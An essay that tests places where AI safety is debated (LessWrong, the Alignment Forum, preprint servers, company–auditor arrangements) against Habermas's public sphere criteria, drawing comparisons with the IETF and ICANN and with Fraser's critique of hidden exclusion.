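# Habermas's Public Sphere Criteria as a Test of AI Safety Debate

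## Habermas's criteria and the places where AI safety is debated

The public sphere is the space between private life and the state in which people form opinions on shared matters by discussing them. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) gave the term its present meaning. His book *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962, English translation 1989) traces the history of the idea. Habermas argued that a new kind of public took shape in the coffee houses of Britain, the salons of France and the learned table societies of Germany. Private people met there to discuss literature and art, and later also trade and government. He called this practice rational-critical debate, meaning public discussion in which people expect claims, including those of the powerful, to be accepted or rejected on the strength of the arguments.

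*The Public Sphere* (Habermas, 1974), the English version of a 1964 encyclopedia article, gave a shorter definition. Part of the public sphere forms whenever private individuals gather to discuss matters of general interest, acting neither as business people looking after their own affairs nor as subjects of a state bureaucracy. The state carries out what citizens in the political public sphere ask of it, but is not part of that sphere. Habermas added that such a public can influence government through legislatures only where citizens have access to the information they need to control the government.

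AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or through a loss of human control. Researchers, companies, civil society groups and officials argue about it in many forums, meaning lasting places of discussion, online or offline, with their own rules of entry and conduct. Two kinds of participant have a special position: frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and auditors (also called evaluators), the outside people or bodies that test a developer's models or safety practices. Governments and companies have much more reason to heed the outcome of these debates if arguments win on their merits than if rank, money or secrecy decides the matter. Habermas's criteria offer a way to find out which of these happens.

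### The three criteria

By the first decade of the eighteenth century, London had some 3,000 coffee houses, each with a core of regulars. Sons of princes and counts mixed with sons of watchmakers and shopkeepers in the salons. The German societies were fewer, and many of their members were academics. These places differed in size, manners and topics, but all of them organised discussion, usually ongoing, among private people. Habermas drew three "institutional criteria" from what they had in common, which he set out on pages 36 and 37 of the English edition.

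Disregard of status is the rule that rank, office and economic dependence do not count in judging an argument. Habermas writes that dealings between guests, "far from presupposing the equality of status, disregarded status altogether", so nobody had to believe that a count and a shopkeeper were equals in the outside world. Guests dropped the ceremony due to rank and treated one another with the tact that equals show. Only then could the better argument prevail over a speaker of higher rank. During the discussion, the prestige of public office carried no weight, and in principle neither did economic dependence. In Habermas's words, "Laws of the market were suspended as were laws of the state."

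The criterion of common concern requires people to discuss matters that an authority had previously reserved to itself. Church and state had long held a monopoly on interpretation, both from the pulpit and in philosophy, literature and art. Once writers and artists produced work for a market, private readers and spectators had to decide for themselves what it meant, and they did so by reasoning with one another. A group whose members treated each other as equals would still fail this criterion if they questioned nothing that church or state had declared settled.

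A public is inclusive in principle if it never permanently shuts out the wider public, even if few people take part at a given time. On Habermas's account, a small coffee-house circle could not become a clique, because its members knew that they belonged to a larger public of readers, listeners and spectators. He limits that larger public to people with property and education. Within those limits, "everyone had to be able to participate", and a group of regulars could claim at most to speak for the rest or educate them. Journals also carried discussion between circles. When Joseph Addison and Richard Steele launched the *Tatler* in 1709, the coffee-house circles had become so numerous that only a journal could keep them in touch. Readers sent in letters, the editor printed a selection every week, and the coffee houses then discussed what he had printed.

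### Freedom from market and state

Freedom from market and state is part of the criterion of disregard of status, rather than a separate criterion. It concerns the standing of the speakers. Who a speaker's employer, creditor or minister is should not affect how much weight the speaker's words carry. The venue itself can still be privately owned and run for profit, as coffee houses were.

In a familiar summary of Habermas, status should not count, everyone should have access, and debate should be free of economic pressure. This summary omits common concern and treats freedom from economic pressure, a clause of one criterion, as a criterion of its own. It has some basis in the sources. The encyclopedia article mentions access and independence from business and state in its opening lines, and *Habermas's Case for Democracy*, an overview written after Habermas's death in March 2026, describes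 the public as distinct from the market, the family and the political authority of the state. But these passages describe where the public sphere lies in society, while the institutional criteria describe how discussion ran inside it.

That is a serious omission for AI safety. Suppose a forum has anonymous posts, open registration and no commercial sponsor, and its members discuss only how best to run the safety tests that developers have already chosen. It would meet the criteria of status, access and economic freedom, but it would fall short on Habermas's own list because its members never ask whether those tests are enough or whether a company should build the model at all. Those questions would stay with the company, much as questions of doctrine once stayed with the church.

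### An unrealised ideal that commerce helped to create

Habermas did not claim that the coffee houses, salons and societies lived up to their own rules. He wrote of their idea of the public, "If not realized, it was at least consequential", and explained that it had become institutionalised and so stood as an objective claim. One plausible reading is that a guest snubbed in a house that professed to ignore rank could appeal to that rule, while a guest at a royal court had no such rule to appeal to. *Habermas's Case for Democracy* calls this way of arguing immanent critique, in which the critic measures an institution against the norms implicit in its own practice rather than an outside moral standard.

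Given this concession, a modern forum does not fail the test simply because its practice falls short, since the original forums fell short too. But a lenient judge could excuse almost any forum by claiming that the ideal behind each gap between rule and practice will have its effects later. A fair test therefore has to check whether the forum has a rule that participants can invoke, and whether invoking it ever changes what happens. Habermas came to doubt that exposing a gap is enough. He later remarked that "bourgeois consciousness had become cynical", meaning that people confronted with the gap might simply ignore it.

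Commerce is a further complication, because in Habermas's history it helped create this public. In the first decades of the eighteenth century, publishers replaced patrons in commissioning authors, and a reading public grew up around the books they sold. Music had served worship, court festivities and ceremony until concert societies began to charge for admission. This made performances a commodity, and for the first time an audience gathered to listen to music for its own sake. Painting changed in a similar way once artists had to work for the market and the Paris Academy held regular exhibitions. In 1747 the critic La Font compared a painting on show to a printed book or a staged play, which anyone has the right to judge. Habermas claims more generally that the process that made culture a commodity also opened it to discussion and made the public inclusive in principle.

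This is consistent with the suspended laws of the market. Readers got their books by buying them, but what they had paid, or who paid them, was not supposed to matter once the discussion began. Habermas blamed a later, commercial mass media for the decline of the public sphere. But given his account of its origins, company ownership or profit does not settle whether a present-day forum meets the criteria. A critic has to show that the owner's interests affect what people say or see there.

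### Four questions for a present-day forum

To apply any of this, a researcher needs something to observe. The political theorist Lincoln Dahlberg thought that most empirical work on the public sphere suffered from poorly specified criteria. Dahlberg, in *The Habermasian Public Sphere*, set out six conditions to remedy this:

- participants exchange reasons for and against disputed claims
- they examine their own values and interests critically (reflexivity)
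- they consider the matter from the position of everyone it may affect (ideal role taking)
- they are sincere about their intentions and disclose relevant information
- everyone affected has both the right and an equal ability to take part
- discussion is free from the influence of state and corporate interests.

Dahlberg took these conditions from Habermas's later theory of communication. He considers the 1962 criteria out of date because Habermas had since agreed with critics that the book suffered from a "collapsing of norm and description", meaning that it drew its standard from the institutions it described. This objection is strong against anyone who treats Georgian London as proof that the ideal is valid. It matters less if the criteria serve only as questions, and in that role they have a practical advantage. They concern the rules of a place, and an observer can find evidence of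 those rules in membership lists, moderation logs and contracts, whereas reflexivity, role taking and sincerity are largely states of mind that an observer has to infer.

Dahlberg's last condition is that influence should run from the public sphere to the state and the economy, never the other way. It is still worth treating separately because it covers cases that the 1962 clause on speakers does not clearly cover, such as an owner who hides certain posts from everyone, regardless of who wrote them. Adding outside control to the three criteria gives four questions.

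1. Do people judge an argument apart from the rank, fame or employer of its author? An observer can check whether some members' votes weigh more than others', whether reviewers see authors' names, and how often objections from unknown people get a reply.
2. Can participants question matters that a company or government has reserved to itself? Here the evidence lies in the topics that the rules exclude, in who sets the agenda, and in whether decisions such as the release of a model ever come up for discussion.
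3. Who may enter, and who does? Written entry rules answer the first half. Rejection rates, the make-up of the membership and the share of posts that comes from the most active members help with the second.
4. Can an owner, funder, employer or government determine what people say or who sees it? Sources of income, advertising, participants' affiliations and the power to remove or demote posts all bear on this.

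Dahlberg's *Extending the Public Sphere through Cyberspace* is an older example of such observation. It applied the six conditions to Minnesota E-Democracy, which had run an e-mail list on state politics since 1994. The list did well on independence from outside control. Volunteers ran it, it had no ties to parties or companies, and it took no commercial advertising, although it relied on privately owned networks. It did worse on participation. Over one year, 28 of the 276 people who posted wrote more than 75% of the messages, and roughly 170 other subscribers posted nothing. Among posters whose signatures indicated a gender in the summer of 1998, about 80% were men. One woman complained that the men usually "stepped over" women's comments, a failure to disregard status that could not be detected from entry rules.

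The figures come from the 1990s and do not cover AI forums, but two points about method still apply. A forum can do well on one question and badly on another, so a single overall score would mislead. The numbers also need interpretation. Dahlberg pointed out that uneven posting does not prove that anyone felt silenced, since some journalists, politicians and legislative staff had joined only to follow the debate. The organisers responded to the uneven posting by limiting each person to two messages a day, and the number of authors per discussion rose, so forum rules can change who speaks even where they cannot remove the inequalities people bring with them.

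### Where people argue about AI safety

Two online forums developed around the AI safety research community. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 for people interested in improving their reasoning, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018 for research on making very powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs both forums and depends largely on private donations.

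Anyone can submit a post to LessWrong, but moderators review every new user's first submission. According to the site's *Rejected Content Section*, they give reasons when they reject something and leave the text where others can read it. The site's guide for new users warns that newcomers who write about AI face a particularly high standard. It advises them to show that they know the existing arguments on a topic, but says they may dispute positions common on the site.

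The Alignment Forum is much harder to enter. Its 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, which is still online, puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people. Members post without review and can promote other people's work to the forum. Outsiders may submit work for review, or post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes it. Working on alignment professionally, even very well, does not guarantee membership. In 2021 the members came from research organisations, including the frontier developers OpenAI and DeepMind, and from their collaborators. A board that included representatives of major alignment organisations oversaw important decisions. In the LessWrong discussion *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a reply on the forum's behalf compared a member to a curator and noted that most people with posts on the Alignment Forum are not members.

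Preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, are open to a wider range of authors but also have gatekeepers. Cohen (2026), the director of the social science server SocArXiv, reported that it stopped taking most new papers on AI topics for about three months, starting in November 2025. The pause covered papers that tested or proposed AI models and theories about the future of AI, but moderators still admitted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case. One reason Cohen gave was pressure on the moderators. Lightcone described a similar strain at LessWrong, where new content more than tripled in 2025 and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. In both cases, the number of people available to read submissions limited access, and this most affected newcomers or work about AI.

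The other main places where AI safety is debated are research conferences, commercial platforms, government procedures and private arrangements between developers and auditors. A platform is an online service that hosts other people's discussion and controls who sees it.

| Place of debate | Who runs it | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit | Anyone may read and submit; moderators review first submissions |
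| AI Alignment Forum | The LessWrong team, with a board for major decisions | Anyone may read; some 50 to 100 members post freely (2021 figure); others go through review |
| Preprint servers | Universities, scholars' groups and nonprofits | Anyone may read; authors must pass moderation |
| Research conferences | Scholarly associations and nonprofits, often with company sponsors | Authors whose papers pass peer review; others who register, usually for a fee |
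| Commercial social platforms | The companies that own them | Anyone who opens an account and accepts the company's terms |
| Government consultations | A ministry, agency or legislature | Usually anyone who responds before the deadline |
| Drafting groups for codes and standards | A public authority or standards body | People whom the organiser appoints or admits |
| Company–auditor arrangements | The developer and the auditor, usually by contract | Auditors whom the developer admits; the public sees only what they release |

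Habermas started from ongoing discussion among private people, and not all of these places fit that description. The two community forums fit it best, and social platforms fit it at least in form. Conferences fit it partly, since many of the same people meet year after year. Respondents to a consultation mostly address the agency and seldom each other, and the exchange ends on a set date. An auditor working under contract is conducting professional business, a role that people set aside when they form a public, according to Habermas's 1964 definition. Consultations and audits still matter to the debate because they can carry arguments to decision-makers or supply evidence for others to argue about.

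Habermas's history also includes groups that met in secret, such as the Masonic lodges and many table societies. He explained their secrecy as protection, because open criticism threatened those in power and so had to develop out of their sight. This justification lapsed once public debate was established, and the societies that stayed closed became exclusive associations, cut off from the public they had helped to form. A confidential audit can be judged similarly. The auditor may need to promise secrecy to get access from the developer, but the findings become a matter for the public only when outsiders can read and dispute them.

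## The view that a technical forum can meet the criteria

An AI safety forum's failure to meet Habermas's standards would mean little if no real forum could ever meet them. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann made this complaint about Habermas's theory, arguing that fair discussion must happen at some point, not just be possible. The legal scholar Michael Froomkin replied in *Habermas@discourse.net* (2003), a *Harvard Law Review* article, arguing that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) already conducts its discussions much as Habermas requires. The IETF writes the basic technical standards that let computers exchange data over the internet.

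Froomkin tested the IETF against discourse ethics, Habermas's later theory of how a group can justify its rules, rather than against the three criteria of 1962. His result therefore applies to those criteria only where the two sets of standards overlap.

### What discourse ethics requires

According to discourse ethics, a rule is valid only if everyone it may affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Habermas calls a real discussion about which rules to adopt a practical discourse. Froomkin takes three conditions for it from Habermas:

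1. every relevant voice gets a hearing
2. participants bring forward the best arguments available in the present state of knowledge
3. only the better argument determines whether participants say yes or no.

These conditions exclude what Habermas calls strategic behaviour, getting one's way by threats, promises, tricks or hidden agendas instead of by persuasion. Froomkin also demands self-reflection, meaning that participants should examine their own position and be able to explain how their procedure came about and why its results deserve respect.

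The legal theorist Lawrence Solum gave a version that is easier to check against a forum's rules. Under the rules in his *Conditions of Rational Discourse*, everyone able to communicate may take part, and each participant has an equal chance to make proposals, question any proposal, and express beliefs, wishes and needs. No compulsion, from inside or outside the discussion, may prevent anyone from using these rights. These rules overlap considerably with the 1962 criteria. Open participation corresponds to being inclusive in principle, and the right to question any proposal is close to common concern. The ban on compulsion covers much of what disregard of status requires regarding office and economic dependence.

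Habermas's earlier work described an "ideal speech situation", which critics took to mean a discussion free of all the usual limits of time, knowledge and power. Froomkin does not claim that the IETF achieves this. Real participants have limited information and cannot step outside their own upbringing, so they can never be sure that everyone affected would agree. At best, they produce rules that are provisionally legitimate, apply only to their own group and remain open to revision. Froomkin uses the term "best practical discourse" for a discussion that meets Habermas's conditions or comes extremely close. He admits that the term may not be strictly faithful to Habermas, since some passages seem to require full compliance. Solum doubts that the later Habermas gave up the ideal version. This matters little for judging forums, because a forum that comes close would be enough to show that the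 standard can be used to distinguish better discussions from worse ones.

### How the IETF makes a standard

In Froomkin's account of the IETF at the start of the 2000s, the organization had no formal membership. Anyone could propose a standard, attend the three meetings held each year, or join the mailing list of a working group, the unit that drafts a standard. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which manages the process, wrote each group's charter and appointed its chair, the only person in the group with formal rank.

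Discussion took place by e-mail and at the meetings. Many participants could not afford to travel, so the IETF required every decision to go through a mailing list as well. Most groups had a single task and disbanded when they finished it. Froomkin thought this helped to keep personal abuse down.

Working groups decided by rough consensus, which meant more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. They avoided voting, partly because a group without a membership list has no electorate. Avoiding votes also meant that a company could not win merely by sending more employees.

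The IETF published its standards in stages, free of charge, in a series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Once a group had reached rough consensus, its text went to the IESG for public review. A Proposed Standard could become a Draft Standard after at least six months, but only if at least two independently developed products had worked together on all its functions. It could then become a full Internet Standard after at least four more months of successful use. The two-product rule prevented any company from making a standard out of technology that only it could use. It also tested proposals outside the discussion, since even a persuasive one had to result in working software.

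A participant who felt unfairly ignored could appeal to the IETF's leaders, then to the IESG and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversaw the process. These reviews usually delayed a standard by a few weeks. In 1992, participants had revolted against the IAB itself, objecting that it chose its own members, set no limit on their terms and had vague powers. The IETF responded by giving the power to make nominations to a committee of seven, drawn at random from volunteers who had recently attended two meetings. The IETF had no voting procedure, so supporters and opponents of the plan hummed in turn, and the plan passed because its supporters hummed louder.

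Froomkin concluded that these procedures met Habermas's conditions or came very close. Experienced people had a reputation, but each listener decided how much it counted. Everyone could speak, but Froomkin was more cautious about whether everyone was heard. Participants could filter out e-mail from people they disliked, and nobody knew how many silent subscribers were following the argument. The IETF's chair at the time said that being effective there required a willingness to be convinced, but also a thick skin and a loud voice.

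Much of this rests on the IETF's own documents and on Froomkin's experience of a few mailing lists. Froomkin praised a later round of self-criticism at the IETF in *The Admirable IETF Reform Process*, but a commenter named Jeremy Hunsinger replied that the process protected people with seniority, that much of the argument took place in private e-mails, and that the group could ban someone for posting too much. Ned Freed, one of the area directors who manage the IETF's fields of work, answered that no rule limited the number of posts, that the IETF had rarely suspended anyone, and that private talks were acceptable as long as the public list reviewed the resulting choices. But he conceded that private talks could make it hard to find out later why a group had decided as it did. In such cases outsiders can dispute the decision but may not see all the reasons for it.

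*Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) offers more systematic evidence on rank. Area directors made up a constant share of the IETF's active population, less than 1%, but used the mailing lists much more than working group chairs did. The hierarchy also appeared to be growing more diffuse. These findings are consistent with Froomkin's picture of a forum with few formal ranks, but e-mail counts cannot show whether participants defer to an area director's arguments.

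### Three objections to the example

Froomkin considers the objection that the IETF is too male and too dependent on English to count as the best practical discourse. He accepts both facts. On language, he replies that discussion requires people to understand each other, and that English, with about one and a half billion speakers, is the least bad choice. On gender, he replies that e-mail need not reveal who is writing and that the imbalance, though serious, was improving, since a woman, Leslie Daigle, chaired the IAB in 2002. The reply on gender is weak. One appointment is little evidence about the mailing lists, and research that Froomkin himself cites suggests that an adversarial male style of writing, which hiding names would not change, discourages women online.

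Most IETF debates were about technical definitions, which leads to the objection, under the criterion of common concern, that they are too specialised to shed light on public questions. Froomkin's best counterexample is Raven, a mailing list set up in 1999 to discuss whether the IETF should design standards that make wiretapping possible. Such standards might encourage governments to intrude on privacy, but standards that ignored wiretapping could be unusable in countries, including the United States, whose laws require some network operators to allow it. In 2000 the IETF announced that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it wrote standards. Participants had agreed that an international body was the wrong place to design features for the laws of individual countries, although they had not agreed on whether wiretapping was morally right.

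In the Raven debate, engineers openly discussed a matter that governments regarded as theirs to decide, and then rejected what some governments wanted. Similarly, in a smaller debate about unwanted e-mail in 2002, one technical remedy was to make senders' addresses impossible to forge. This would have made anonymous communication nearly impossible, and participants soon turned to the social harm and the need for legislation. Froomkin's reply succeeds, although he accepts that such debates were a minority.

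Froomkin concedes much more to the objection that the IETF example cannot be generalised. IETF participants were unusually good at communicating online and shared a professional background. Most of them stood to gain from having some standard, even one they did not prefer. Anyone dissatisfied could usually create a rival standard and let users choose, at the risk of having few people to communicate with. Failure to agree also had limited consequences, and Froomkin notes in a footnote that "no one dies". He therefore offers the IETF as an inspiration for other forums rather than a template.

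These concessions matter for AI safety because people who warn of catastrophe believe that a failure to agree could lead to deaths, and someone who objects to a new model cannot escape its effects by using a different one. The IETF shows that a demanding standard of discussion is achievable under favourable conditions, but not that it is achievable when participants disagree about whether the product should exist.

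### Employers and their interests

Froomkin wrote that IETF participants worked predominantly for firms with an interest in the outcome. More recent research on the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, suggests that large firms remain important in standard-setting. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) summarises earlier studies of who edited the W3C's standards, joined its groups and wrote to its mailing lists. All of them found that large companies predominated, particularly American and European ones. The W3C's full members are organisations, while people take part in the IETF as individuals, so these findings cannot replace a count of IETF participants by employer.

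Even a very high share of participants from large firms would not refute Froomkin's argument. He argues that everyone has material interests and that what matters is whether people can acknowledge them without manipulating each other or the rules. The 1962 criteria do not require speakers to be independent either.

But Froomkin accepts that participants may distort a discussion if they steer a standard towards an advantage that only their own company knows about. He also argues that people who feel a duty to act strategically for their clients cannot take part in a best practical discourse. An engineer whose employer expects a particular result is in a similar position. The dominance of large firms therefore makes it less likely that IETF participants argue without strategic motives. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that public mailing lists, the absence of votes and the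 rule about two independent products limit what a company can gain by strategy.

### Higher stakes at ICANN

Froomkin uses the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) to show what happens when a forum only claims these virtues. ICANN has managed the internet's domain name system since 1998, when its founders set it up behind closed doors. It described itself as a bottom-up, consensus-based technical body, much like the IETF.

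The debate over domain names was far more contentious. Some people wanted many new endings to compete with .com, and others wanted none. Companies competed for the lucrative right to manage the most attractive names, while trademark owners and the holders of disputed names wanted opposite rules. Froomkin writes that many of the newcomers saw the debate as part of the economy, not the public sphere.

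ICANN's procedures also took power away from ordinary participants, whereas the IETF had given them more after they protested in 1992. ICANN's board sometimes considered documents after two days' public notice, or none. The US Department of Commerce had insisted that users elect half of the board, but ICANN allowed them to elect only five of the nine promised directors and then moved to abolish the elections. It also required one of its own directors, Karl Auerbach, to sign a confidentiality agreement before he could inspect company records, until a California court ruled in his favour.

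Froomkin argues that discourse ethics can still work where large sums and opposed interests are involved, because the theory requires agreement on the procedure for making decisions, not on each decision. In CircleID's *Interview With Michael Froomkin*, he added that voting is a legitimate way to make many decisions that cannot wait, though not those about fundamental rights. He blames ICANN's failures mainly on its design.

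The comparison does not fully support that diagnosis. The two bodies differed in design and in stakes, so it cannot show which of these differences did more harm. Froomkin is also unsure whether consensus was achievable at ICANN. He was a founding member of ICANNWatch, a website critical of the organisation, although the cancelled elections and the court ruling do not depend on his opinion. ICANN is the closer parallel for AI safety, because developers have large investments at stake and a decision to delay a model can benefit one company at the expense of another. A forum for that debate needs rules that participants can accept even when they expect to lose some decisions.

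### Several venues for AI

Froomkin's case also depends on participants who can follow the discussion. Alexander Buhmann and Christian Fieseler, who write on business ethics, start from the opposite situation, where AI developers know far more than everyone else, and distinguish three kinds of opacity.

- Strategic opacity is deliberate. A developer conceals how a system works to protect users' privacy or its own competitive position, or to avoid being held to account.
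- Expert opacity means that specialists can understand a system but lay people cannot.
- True opacity means that even the developers cannot fully trace how a system reaches its results or what effects it will have in the long run.

Each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. A developer can end strategic opacity by disclosing what it has concealed. Expert opacity requires explanation, and disclosing more may make it worse if people cannot cope with the volume. True opacity requires repeated observation of a system in use, including by the people it affects, because they notice consequences that the developers do not.

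Buhmann and Fieseler also set three conditions for deliberation about AI. People who may suffer harm need equal access to the discussion, and that access has to last because the systems keep changing. They need information about the problem and the proposed solutions, and a real chance to voice concerns and revise their views. Public code repositories meet some of these conditions but not others. They are open to everyone and contain plenty of information, but experts dominate the discussion on them.

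Buhmann and Fieseler propose "distributed deliberation", in which experts and citizens discuss AI in several connected venues instead of a single forum. They argue that companies should go beyond obeying the law by opening the design of their systems to scrutiny and joining discussions with government and civil society, even though complete transparency is impossible. They expect companies to have their own reasons to take part, such as protecting their reputation and learning from people outside the industry.

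This model is more realistic about unequal knowledge than a single open mailing list, but it describes how deliberation should work, and the incentives in it are uneven. A company usually benefits when the public understands its product, so it has reason to reduce expert opacity. It has much less reason to give up strategic opacity when disclosure would reveal a serious fault or help a competitor. The IETF depended less on goodwill, because a company that kept its specification secret could not turn it into a standard.

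### A test of the extinction argument

Habermas's theory can be used to test what people say as well as the rules under which they say it. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) applies it to the argument that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, if not inevitable, and could cause human extinction if people do not control it. Habermas says that a speaker trying to reach an understanding makes three "validity claims": truth (the speaker's factual assumptions are correct), truthfulness (the speaker means what he or she says) and rightness (the statement fits legitimate norms). The paper concludes that the extinction argument fails at least partly on all three.

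Westerstrand and colleagues draw on the philosophy of mind to dispute the extinction argument. They argue that intelligence and consciousness are not properties of brain matter and depend on having a body and living in a world shared with others, and they infer that engineers cannot build a machine with superior intelligence. Many philosophers and AI researchers reject this view, and Westerstrand and colleagues acknowledge that research on the question continues. They also treat intelligence and consciousness as nearly the same thing, but the extinction argument depends only on a system being better than people at planning and acting, whether or not it is conscious. They accept that AI would be an existential risk if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons, but they attribute that risk to the people.

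On truthfulness, Westerstrand and colleagues give examples of speakers who had something to gain. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned about the dangers of the kind of AI his company aimed to build. OpenAI called for regulation but lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. The British government spoke of extinction while pursuing a strategy to become an "AI superpower". Westerstrand and colleagues say that they did not analyse all the public arguments, that they cannot know what speakers intend, and that some speakers are probably sincere. Yet they conclude that the lack of truthfulness is clear, which is a stronger claim than selected examples can support.

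Habermas allows participants to question a speaker's sincerity. But an insincere warning can still be correct, and his criterion of disregard of status requires people to judge the warning without regard to who employs the speaker. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check a claim more carefully.

They object to the argument's claim to rightness because it relies on Western ideas of individual freedom and on longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most. They are right that longtermism is controversial, but a person can want to prevent extinction simply for the sake of people now alive. Their method also has a more general limit. In Habermas's theory, the participants test validity claims by arguing with one another, so the verdict of three scholars can contribute to that debate but cannot settle it.

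Westerstrand and colleagues also argue that AI companies supply both the hopeful and the alarming accounts of AI that reach the public, and that this draws attention and money away from harms such as discrimination. This part of their analysis is more useful for judging forums because an observer can check it by looking at who sets the agenda and whose concerns receive a reply, without guessing at motives.

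### How AI safety differs from internet standards

| Feature | IETF, as Froomkin described it | AI safety debate |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Anyone could join a mailing list or attend a meeting | Varies from open forums with moderation to private arrangements |
| Thing under discussion | A published specification | Often a model that only its developer can fully inspect |
| Test of a claim | Independent products had to work together | Outsiders often rely on limited access or on the developer's own results |
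| End of a discussion | Rough consensus, then publication | The developer usually decides whether to release a model, within the law |
| Appeal | To IETF leaders, the IESG and then the IAB | No appeal body common to the different forums |
| Shared interest | Most participants gained from having some standard | Participants disagree about whether to build some systems at all |
| Exit | Usually possible through a rival standard | People cannot opt out of the effects of a model that others release |
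| Cost of failing to agree | Limited | Possibly severe, if the warnings are correct |

The most important of these differences is access to the thing under discussion. IETF participants could all read a proposed standard, write software that followed it and run it. An unknown student who thought a protocol would fail could demonstrate the failure, and everyone else could repeat the demonstration. Nobody had to take the student's word or know who the student was. Outsiders usually cannot inspect a frontier model this way, because the developer keeps its parameters, training data and many test results private. When the developer says the model is safe and a critic disagrees, other people often have to decide whom to trust, and they are likely to judge by reputation and employer.

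Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and examine them. This removes much of the strategic opacity but not the true opacity. Testing can show whether two programs that follow the same protocol exchange data correctly, but a model that behaves safely in a thousand tests may still behave differently in a situation that nobody has tried.

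## Two objections: hidden exclusion and the claims of expertise

Habermas's rule of disregarding status has critics on two opposite sides. The political philosopher Nancy Fraser argues that people cannot set status aside just by agreeing to, and that a forum which claims to have done so favours those who are already advantaged. Defenders of expertise argue that a debate about dangerous technology should not disregard status, because some participants know far more than others and some findings are unsafe to share. If either side is right, a forum could meet Habermas's 1962 criteria and still be a poor place to argue about AI safety.

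### Fraser's case against "as if" equality

Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, does not want to give up the idea of a public sphere. She calls it indispensable because it keeps apart the state, the market and the places where citizens argue. Socialists who ignored the difference assumed that if the state controlled the economy, the citizens did too. Fraser's target is the particular version of the idea in Habermas's book, which she calls bourgeois and masculinist. She questions four of its assumptions:

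- people can deliberate as if they were social equals when they are not
- one comprehensive public is better than several competing ones
- discussion should keep to the common good and leave private interests out
- a democratic public sphere needs a sharp separation between civil society and the state.

The first assumption underlies disregard of status. Fraser accepts that formal bars based on sex, property and race eventually disappeared, but she argues that status still matters inside a forum that everyone may enter. The guests in Habermas's account talked only as if they were equals, and the manners that governed their talk were a mark of class. People without those manners could speak but were not taken seriously. Fraser's modern example is the faculty meeting. Research on mixed-sex groups found that men interrupt women more than women interrupt men, that men speak more often and for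 longer, and that the group ignores women's contributions more often.

Fraser concludes that no forum is culturally neutral. Each favours some ways of speaking, usually those of the more powerful groups. Pretending that inequality does not exist makes matters worse, because nobody can then raise it without seeming to break the rules. Fraser would have participants discuss it openly. She also thinks that people can take part as equals only where society itself is roughly equal, by which she means free of lasting relations of dominance, even if incomes differ.

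This argument fits AI safety forums quite well. A contributor may need no title or degree, but does need good English, a specialised vocabulary and time to read years of earlier discussion. Suppose a nurse has watched a diagnostic system fail in the same way several times. The nurse has relevant evidence, but may present it as a story about patients, where regular members expect a general claim with a probability attached. The members could dismiss the post as badly argued and sincerely believe that they had ignored the nurse's occupation. Hiding names would not help, because the post's style would still count against it.

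The argument is weaker as a claim about every forum. Fraser writes that setting inequality aside "usually" helps dominant groups, but the research on meetings only shows that inequality persists in open discussion. It does not compare groups that try to disregard rank with groups that do not. And if rough social equality is a necessary condition, every existing forum fails, so the condition does not help in choosing between them. Fraser avoids this problem in the rest of the essay by asking which arrangements come closest to equal participation in an unequal society.

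### Who the coffee houses and salons left out

Fraser supports her case with the work of three historians. Joan Landes found that French republicans built their public life in deliberate opposition to the salons, where women had influence. They dismissed salon culture as artificial, effeminate and aristocratic, and praised a more austere way of speaking as rational, virtuous and manly. At the height of Jacobin rule, they formally excluded women from political life. On this account, the ideal of rational speech helped shut women out.

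Geoff Eley extended the argument to England and Germany. In the clubs and societies that supported the new public, middle-class men learned to think of themselves as fit to govern, and they used these groups to set themselves apart from the aristocracy and working people. Fraser finds it ironic that men who praised openness and the suspension of rank used that praise to mark themselves as a superior group. She adds that this does not fatally damage the ideal, since other people can use it for other purposes.

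Much of the evidence of exclusion is in Habermas's own book. *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* records that London's coffee houses admitted only men, and that the women of London society campaigned against them without success. Women shaped the style of the French salons, but conversation there was guaranteed to have no immediate political consequences. In the coffee houses, debate about literature soon spread to economic and political disputes, and Habermas suggests that the absence of women may have been one reason.

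Poverty excluded many more people. At the start of the eighteenth century, more than half the population lived on the margins of subsistence, and most of them could neither read nor afford books. In Britain, a larger share of people were illiterate than in Elizabethan times. Habermas also notes that women and dependents were barred from the political public by law as well as in fact, although female readers, apprentices and servants were often more active in the literary public than the male heads of household. He describes the fully developed public sphere as resting on a fiction, in which property owners saw themselves simply as human beings.

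These facts damage the criterion of inclusiveness more than the other two. Habermas could argue that the public was open in principle to a poor man, who might one day acquire property and education. That defence does not work for a woman excluded from a coffee house, because she could do nothing to qualify. The rule itself excluded her, whereas Habermas's concession that the ideal went unrealised sounds like an admission about practice. A present-day forum should therefore get no credit for being open in principle if it excludes people for something they cannot change.

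Exclusion also lowers the quality of the debate. Fraser, in *Transnationalizing the Public Sphere*, explains that open discussion is supposed to discredit views that cannot survive criticism. This works only if the people with the relevant criticism are present and able to speak.

### Counterpublics

Mary Ryan, the third historian, described how women in nineteenth-century North America entered public life without the vote. Wealthier women founded their own charitable and moral reform societies, and used the language of motherhood and the home to justify public activity. Some working-class women supported protests that men led, others joined street demonstrations, and campaigners for women's rights directly attacked women's exclusion from public life. Fraser concludes that the bourgeois public was never the only public. It competed from the beginning with others, including peasant, working-class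 and nationalist publics, and Habermas idealised it partly because he did not examine them.

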